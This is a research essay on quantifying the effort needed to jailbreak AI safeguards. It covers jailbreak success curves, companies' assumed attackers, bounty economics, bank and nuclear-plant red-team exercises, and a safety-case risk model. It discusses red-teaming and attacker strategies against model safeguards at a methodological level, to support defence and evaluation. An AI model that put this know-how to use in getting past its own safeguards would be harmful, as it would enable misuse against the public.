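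The resulting curve shows the share of tasks on which the software has succeeded after one strategy, after two, and so on. Talokar and colleagues also add up the curve's ten values to get a single number, which is higher when jailbreaks come sooner.

Suppose the software breaks agent A on 60% of tasks with its first strategy and on no more with the next nine. It breaks agent B on another 6% of tasks with each strategy, which also adds up to 60% after ten. An ordinary report would give both agents the same rate, but an attacker who tries only one strategy succeeds ten times as often against A. The summary number reflects this difference, at 6.0 for A and 3.3 for B.

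The full curve also gives some indication of how an agent would hold up against attackers with a larger budget than the tester's. A's curve is flat after the first strategy, while B's is still rising when the test ends. With 15 strategies, B might well prove weaker than A, even though it looks safer by the summary number.

In the real tests, the software got the model Qwen3-Next to complete much more of the harmful tasks than a single request did. The average score was 35 out of 100 for single requests, 68 with up to five strategies and 73 with up to ten. The difference between the last two scores is within the margin of error.

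The same statistics can isolate the effect of one attribute of the attacker, such as language. Talokar and colleagues repeated the attacks in six other languages and compared results on the same tasks. The agents were not consistently easier to jailbreak in less widely supported languages, although earlier studies of chatbots had suggested they would be.

These curves measure effort in strategies, which are hard to convert into an attacker's hours or dollars. FAR.AI estimates costs in dollars, but only for its own search method. A human expert would produce a different curve against the same agent, so each curve needs a description of the attacker who produced it.

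### The attackers companies name

Many AI companies have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will test for severe dangers and respond to any they find. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these on 65 criteria. One criterion was whether a company justifies how hard it tries to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, including whether that effort matches realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90% on this criterion, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

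The frameworks did worse on two other points. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Ten of the 12 scored 10% or less for tracking changes outside the company, such as attackers becoming more capable. A company that doesn't track such changes could keep testing against last year's attacker even as AI makes attackers much stronger. The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, which may be more or less than what they do.

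Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the same 12 companies' frameworks as they stood in April 2026. The table paraphrases nine of them.

| Company | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Someone with about an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical training; moderately resourced teams with expert support | None |
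| Google DeepMind | Attackers with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
| Magic | Non-experts and experts | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups with high skill | No attacker, but flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find |
| OpenAI | Novices with basic training; experts; terrorists | Lone actors; professional hackers |
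| Cohere, Naver, Nvidia | None | None |

Only Magic gives the attacker both a deadline and a budget, so its description is the only one a tester could follow without guessing. A "well-resourced" attacker could have a budget of $1 million or $1 billion. Stelling and colleagues scored an older version of Meta's framework. In a newer version, Meta promises to consider an attacker's money, computing power, restricted materials and laboratories. DeepSeek and MiniMax have published very little about the attackers they expect, although anyone can download their models and the companies can't withdraw a model after releasing it.

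Anthropic named an attacker when it reported the limits of its tests. According to Zhang, the company said in February 2026 that even extensive testing couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It added that clearly ruling out the next level of capability might soon be difficult or impossible with current methods.

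This is more informative than a low success rate, because readers learn where the assurance stops. The tests fell short because of the amount of work required. If such a programme had as many people as RAND's fourth tier, it could put in 180,000 hours a year, 60 times the effort in the Constitutional Classifiers bounty. No developer is likely to pay for that much testing of a model it will replace within months.

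### Is this false precision?

Attacker profiles are partly guesswork, and exact-looking tiers can hide this. Zhang based the financial tiers mainly on 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. Zhang describes the top tier as preliminary, and an important example for it is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $69 million in today's money on making sarin. The time tiers rely partly on a database of 1,360 terrorism cases, only 272 of which had usable dates. For hackers, Zhang had to use the time between a break-in and its discovery, which leaves out all the preparation.

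RAND had similar trouble with its most capable attackers. The experts it consulted agreed much less about what the top two tiers could do than about the bottom three, and many said that most of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also warns that an attack's cost is a poor guide to what states will do, because a state that has already built its tools pays only the small extra cost of using them again.

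Even with good data, people can apply the tiers inconsistently. Zhang's microbiologist has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer products but gets a 2 for technical sophistication, the tier for people who run their own models. The criminals have "intermediate" technical skill and rented infrastructure, but they are rated one tier higher on each than seems to fit. If three of the 12 ratings in the worked examples are debatable, two companies could easily give the same attacker different profiles.

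Zhang argues that every test already involves an assumption about the attacker. If two contractors spend 20 hours and $500 of computing on a model, the result applies to attackers with about that much skill, time and money, whether or not the report mentions it. Leaving the attacker out of the report only makes it easier for readers to believe that the test covers attacks by a state.

This answer is convincing about the resources the testers used, because those are on record, but less convincing about whether any real criminal gang resembles two contractors with 20 hours. A good report would therefore give exact figures for the test and a range for the attacker. Zhang's method allows ranges, such as a time horizon of up to a month. A curve of success against effort also helps, because a reader who thinks the gang has twice as much time can look further along it.

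A company could still choose a weak attacker so that its model passes. If it has to publish the attacker's profile first, outsiders can at least object before the test starts. They can't expect the company to test every profile, since Zhang's tiers allow 12,500.

The six attributes describe what attackers can do, but not what they hope to gain. A tester could match a thief in every row of Zhang's table and still give up sooner because the tester has less to gain.

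## Can payment or staged attacks reproduce a real attacker's motives?

The obvious way to give testers more to gain is to pay them more. The price they accept may also be a measure of how secure the system is. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed rating a system by its "cost to break", the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. Nobody can calculate this cost in advance, but a company can narrow it down by offering rewards.

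A claimed reward puts an upper limit on the cost of breaking a system. If a tester hands over a working attack for $20,000, a criminal could presumably have bought it for the same price. An unclaimed reward gives a lower limit, but only if the company pays for every distinct flaw, fixes each one and keeps the offer open until the reports stop. By then, anyone who thought they could find another flaw for less than the reward should have done so. A company could also measure a competitor's product this way, with a trusted third party confirming the purchase so that the competitor didn't learn about the flaw and fix it.

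Both limits depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The upper limit is valid only if finders don't care who buys. Many people who would report a bioweapons jailbreak to Anthropic for $35,000 wouldn't sell it to a terrorist at any price, so the terrorist's cost may be much higher. The lower limit is valid only if nobody pays more than the company. A $35,000 reward could stay unclaimed because someone found the jailbreak and sold it elsewhere for $50,000.

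Bounty hunters also want to be paid for risk. If a flaw takes an average of 2,000 hours to find, a $200,000 reward just covers the average cost of finding it at $100 an hour. But someone who works all 2,000 hours still has a 37% chance of earning nothing, and few people would risk a year's income on those odds.

Even an accurate estimate of the cost to break a system is hard to compare with what an attacker stands to gain. In Schechter's example, a system that costs $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100, unless the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts. The cost of a universal jailbreak is very easy to spread. If a jailbreak costs $50,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, it needs to be worth only $50 to each.

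### Reporting a flaw or using it

A bounty hunter who finds a flaw can exploit it instead of reporting it. Suppose a hunter finds a way to empty a smart contract that holds $10 million. If the hunter cares only about money and doesn't fear arrest, the bounty for reporting the flaw has to exceed $10 million, which would leave the owner no better off than if the money had been stolen.

Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues (2018), in *Enter the Hydra*, found a way to lower this price by running several independently written versions of the contract side by side. If their results for a transaction differ, the contract stops, pays a bounty to whoever caused the difference and lets the owners recover their money. A thief therefore needs an input that makes every version fail in the same way. The "exploit gap" measures how much rarer such inputs are than inputs that break at least one version. Using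 data from an old NASA experiment, they estimated an average gap of 4,400 for three versions.

Someone who has broken one version can claim the bounty, or keep quiet and look for an attack on all three, at the risk that an honest hunter claims the bounty first. If honest hunters together find flaws α times as fast as the attacker, the attacker finds the full attack in time with probability 1/(α × gap + 1). With α at 1 and a gap of 4,400, that is one chance in 4,401 of getting $10 million, which is worth about $2,270 on average, so any larger bounty makes reporting the better choice.

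The result depends heavily on the gap. With a gap of 75, a cautious estimate from the same experiment, the bounty would have to be about $132,000. The result also depends on honest hunters being able to claim the bounty first. On a blockchain, an attacker can see a rival's pending claim and get their own processed before it. The attacker then loses nothing by keeping quiet, and the bounty has to exceed $10 million again. The researchers' solution is to hide claims among ordinary payments until it is too late to overtake them.

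The design makes complete attacks rare, but anyone who finds one has no financial reason to report it. Breidenbach and colleagues reviewed nine past smart contract failures and thought their design would probably have prevented six. It might have helped only partly with the two largest, which affected $300 million and $180 million.

Running several AI models side by side would probably work less well. Two models rarely give identical answers, so a disagreement doesn't reveal a flaw. They also tend to fail to the same attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks that beat the best-protected model often worked on the others.

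The $10 million example has a clear answer because the contract's balance is public and worth about the same to any thief. A biological weapon has no such price, because someone who wants to kill thousands of people won't give up the plan for $35,000 or for $10 million.

A developer could put a price on the harm instead. Suppose a jailbreak adds a one-in-100,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, fixing the jailbreak is worth $1 million. The developer can use that figure to decide how much to spend on finding the jailbreak, but not to estimate how long a terrorist would search for it.

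Some prices for espionage are known, such as NSO's $7 million contracts, but these are what governments pay a supplier. One minister's messages could be worth far more to a particular government, and only that government knows how much. A bounty can't buy off a spy or a terrorist, but it can pay other people to find the flaw first.

### Five ways to pay for a harder search

Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it until somebody reports a flaw. The person who can find the flaw at the lowest cost can't wait for a higher reward, because the person with the next-lowest cost would report it first. But this assumes that the second person's cost is only slightly higher.

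If the reward rises by 1% a week, a hunter who already has the flaw gains by waiting as long as the weekly chance of losing it is below about 1%. The hunter loses it if someone else reports it or the developer happens to fix it. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the weekly chance that someone else finds it is about 0.1%, so the hunter would hoard the flaw and it would stay unfixed. To prevent hoarding, the reward could grow by no more than about 6% a year, at which rate it would take about 12 years to double. Developers replace AI models far sooner than that. The reward could rise faster for jailbreaks if hunters lose them sooner than ordinary flaws, which they may, since any retraining can block a jailbreak by accident.

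Paying for partial progress could help with attacks that take several steps, which competing hunters have a reason to keep secret until they finish. A hunter with a 20% chance of completing an attack that pays $25,000 can expect $5,000 from continuing, minus the cost of the work, so a payment of about $5,000 should persuade them to share the unfinished attack. The bounty for breaking one version of a smart contract works the same way. But hunters would also report steps that lead nowhere or split one find into five, and somebody would have to check every report.

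Retainers pay for a search whether or not it succeeds. For $180,000, a developer could employ one tester for 1,800 hours, with a 59% chance of finding a 2,000-hour flaw. But a tester on a fixed wage earns the same for trying half-heartedly. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, suggest adding a bonus for success and dropping contractors who do much worse than the others. Developers would have to be slow to drop anyone, because even a good tester looking for a 2,000-hour flaw has a 92% chance of finding nothing in a 160-hour month. A developer could also check testers' effort by secretly weakening a few safeguards and counting how many of these planted flaws they find, though these may be easier to find than real ones.

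Rival teams give each other a reason to work hard, and comparing their finds gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are the same. The first team found a third of the second team's flaws. If it also found a third of all flaws, there are 60, and 30 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. But the developer pays for duplicated work, and rivals have a reason to hide useful methods from each other.

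The developer could also pay according to how much harm an answer would enable, which would discourage testers from collecting trivial jailbreaks. But this rewards testers for getting a model to produce the most dangerous material it can, and they then have that material. Experts also have to grade the answers. Harmless substitute questions avoid the danger, but testers may then become good only at unlocking the substitutes.

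Large rewards of any kind can tempt employees to leak a flaw to a friend, or plant one, and share the payment. Schechter wants companies to accept anonymous reports so that middlemen can buy flaws cheaply elsewhere and resell them to the developer, but anonymity would make such fraud harder to catch.

Developers can also spend the money on better search tools. HackerOne's *The Wolves of Vuln Street* describes joint research with economists and policy researchers from MIT and Harvard, which found that such spending reduces attackers' stocks of zero-days more efficiently. HackerOne makes its money from bounties, so it had little reason to exaggerate this finding.

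### Pretending to rob a bank

Regulators can also have professionals imitate a particular attacker. Britain has done this with banks since 2014 in a programme called CBEST, which the Bank of England describes in *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*. The bank being tested hires one company to study who might attack it and what they could learn about it, and to write realistic scenarios. A second company carries out the scenarios on the bank's live systems. Only a small group of the bank's staff knows about the test, so the others respond as they would to a real attack.

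The European Union's version, TIBER-EU, began in the Netherlands. *Lessons Learned and Evolving Practices of the TIBER Framework for Resilience Testing* (Hielkema and Kleijmeer, 2019) explains that separate teams do the research and the attack because testers might otherwise favour the methods they are used to. The European Central Bank's current rules (ECB, 2025) require at least three scenarios and 12 weeks of active testing. Each scenario has "flags", the targets the testers try to reach.

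Real attackers may have months to prepare and aren't bound by law or morality, so the rules let a bank give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to its internal network. Any extra information should be something an advanced attacker could have obtained with more time and fewer scruples. The bank shouldn't hand over the flag itself or switch off its security controls, and it has to record each leg-up. With a leg-up, a 12-week test can show what would happen after a break-in, but it no longer measures how hard the break-in would have been.

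Testers who copy only known attackers will miss new methods. The Dutch programme therefore added a "Scenario X", in which testers have more freedom and can try techniques they expect to see in the future.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments in which testers most often imitated highly capable states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. The testers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per assessment. Most of the weaknesses were basic, such as missing security updates, weak passwords, passwords stored in spreadsheets and helpdesks that didn't check who was calling.

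This fits the Equifax case, in which a state apparently had no need for a secret flaw. It also limits what the tests can reveal. Testers have little reason to spend weeks looking for a zero-day when the helpdesk will reset a password for them. Later tests should reveal more once the bank has fixed the easy problems, especially if it changes testers. The Bank of England encourages changing testers because a new company brings different methods.

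The consultancy PwC says TIBER tests give testers less freedom than ordinary red-team exercises do, because testers must follow strict rules on scope while working on live systems. The bank also has a say in the scenarios and in which techniques they may use. These precautions are sensible, since a test that stopped customers' payments would do real damage, but a real attacker doesn't need the bank's approval.

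Banks may also fear what a good test would find. Hielkema and Kleijmeer, who worked at the Dutch central bank, report concerns that supervisors would act on bad results and that this could make banks unwilling to allow "a really daring" test. The central bank therefore made participation voluntary and kept its test team separate from its supervisors, who received only a summary and could read the details at the bank's offices. In its guidance, the central bank calls TIBER primarily a learning exercise (DNB, 2023). Regulation Tomorrow reports that EU law now makes such tests mandatory for significant banks. This brings in banks that would never have volunteered, but it may also give banks a reason to choose a gentle test again.

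### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

American nuclear plants must be able to stop a defined attacking force. To test this, mock attackers stage an armed assault using equipment similar to sophisticated laser tag. They win if they "destroy" enough safety equipment to cause a meltdown in a real attack.

Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that by 1998 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had tested 57 of the 68 nuclear plants then operating with staged attacks. The attackers won at 27 of them (47%), even though the owners had strengthened their security before the tests. The industry then pressed the NRC to end the programme. The NRC did so that summer, but restarted the tests after dissenting staff went to the press.

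After the September 11 attacks, the NRC assumed a larger attacking force, and in 2005 Congress required a test every three years. Lyman says that 5% to 10% of plants now fail each year. The NRC's 2025 results were similar, with 30 exercises rated effective, one marginal and two ineffective. The inspections took place at 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* (2026). The NRC withholds the detailed results from the public, presumably because they would help a real attacker.

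Plants have probably become much safer against the kind of assault they rehearse, and they may also have learned how to pass the test. Either way, the results cover only the attackers in the definition. According to Lyman, the NRC has never required plants to defend against attacks by jets or drones, so a plant could pass every exercise and still be helpless against those.

The exercises may soon become easier to pass. Frazin (2026), in *Nuclear Energy Regulators Roll Back Security Drill Requirements*, reported that companies will lead their own drills from 2028. In the 1990s, the NRC supplied the attackers and chose the scenarios. *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, quotes Lyman, who works for the group, comparing the new drills to professional wrestling. Lyman has campaigned for stricter nuclear security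 for decades, and the industry objects to the cost, but a plant that runs both sides of the exercise does have a conflict of interest, because it benefits when its attackers lose. An AI company has the same conflict when its own staff test a model shortly before a planned release.

### From testers' hours to real-world risk

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Clymer and colleagues wrote one for an imaginary developer whose AI model, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. They define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Their argument uses the testers' effort to estimate risk in four steps.

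1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would ask. Testers try to get useful answers, and the developer records how many requests each tester has fulfilled after a given time.
2. The developer adds the delays that the main test left out. For example, it doesn't ban testers' accounts, but tells them when it would have done so and adds time to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and experts adjust for illegal methods that the team can't use.
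3. Other experts estimate how many novices make a serious attempt each year, how long they keep trying, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time. They do this both for a world without the model and for one where it has no safeguards.
4. The developer works out how much the safeguards slow attackers down and how many would still succeed. It multiplies this number by the expected damage and subtracts the damage expected without the model. The remainder is the risk that the model adds.

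In a hypothetical example, 20 novices make an attempt each year. Half give up after 50 days and half after 150. With an unprotected model, each would make two useful requests a day. Testers find that getting past the safeguards adds a day to each request. A novice therefore needs 150 days instead of 50 to make 100 requests, and has the same chance of success after 150 days as a novice with an unprotected model has after 50.

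| Situation | Chance of success after 50 days | After 150 days | Expected successes a year | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.06 | – |
| Model without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Safeguards cost one day per request | 0.2% | 1% | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Safeguards cost a quarter of a day per request | 0.5% | 2.4% | 0.29 | 0.23 |

In the last row, real attackers are assumed to get past the safeguards four times as fast as the testers did, and the same model adds almost four times as much risk as the developer calculated.

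The estimate therefore depends on the testers' effort in the first step. To address this, Clymer and colleagues include a separate claim in the safety case that individual testers are more competent on average than individual novices, have comparable resources and are well motivated. To support the claim, the developer hires people with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large sums for success and gives them at least as much information as an attacker would have. The testers own no shares in the company, since shareholders could profit if the model passed.

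The claim is plausible for novices because the testers' skill can make up for their weaker motives. An AISI expert who needs seven hours to find a jailbreak may be a reasonable stand-in for an amateur willing to spend months. The claim would be much less plausible for a state, which can employ equally skilled people for longer. The developer also has to guess what would happen after the testers stop, and an attacker with much more to gain would keep going past that point.

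Attackers can also copy one another, but the model treats each attempt as independent. To deal with this, the imaginary developer keeps its testers on after release to search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, and it buys those a novice could afford.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but they think it is generally better than no model. It also makes their guesses visible, so an outsider who thinks attackers are twice as fast as the testers can enter that figure and see how the estimated risk changes.

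### What testers can't copy

Some of an attacker's advantages are off limits to testers whatever they earn.

| Attacker's advantage | Example | Partial substitute | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of patience | Jia Tan's two years of work on XZ Utils | Give testers the access that the patience would have earned | Whether anyone would have become suspicious |
| Crime | Stolen identities in the Chinese tax fraud | Have experts estimate the cost of illegal steps | Whether the estimate is right |
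| Bribery | The Trenchant executive who sold his employer's tools | Ask an employee to play a corrupt colleague | Who would take a bribe, and for how much |
| Indifference to harm | The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026 | Attack a copy of the system | How people would react to real losses |
| Secrecy | Operation Triangulation's four years undetected | Tell only a few staff about the test | How long an attack would stay hidden |

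The first partial remedy is to give testers more access than attackers are likely to have. Giving them details of the safeguards or an employee's login can save months of preparation. *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026) quotes a suggestion from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that a bounty for AI safeguards could be open to anyone, with extra access for trusted testers. However, extra access can also make a safe system look dangerous. If testers succeed only because they had the filter's source code, the developer still has to work out whether an attacker could succeed without it.

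A developer can also require a safety margin, such as 95% confidence that an attacker with a given number of hours has at most a 10% chance of finding a flaw. Under the simple model of search used so far, equally productive testers would have to search without success for about 28 times as long as the attacker. The 3,000-hour bounty on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers would give that confidence only for an attacker with about 105 hours. For RAND's crime syndicate, with its 6,000 hours, the developer would need about 170,000 hours of testing, or $17 million at $100 an hour. If access and skill made the testers ten times as productive, the cost would fall to $1.7 million, but the developer would need good evidence for the factor of ten.

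Monitoring after release has the advantage of observing real attackers. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, risk takes three months to reach the developer's limit after a universal jailbreak appears, so a developer that responds within a month can still fix the safeguards or restrict access in time. But the developer has this time only because the simulated attackers need many answers over a long period. Clymer and colleagues concede that their approach is hard to justify for harms that take only a few requests.

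Monitoring also misses anyone who runs a downloaded model, and it can't detect an attacker who is waiting to use a jailbreak, such as a spy who finds one in March and saves it until October.
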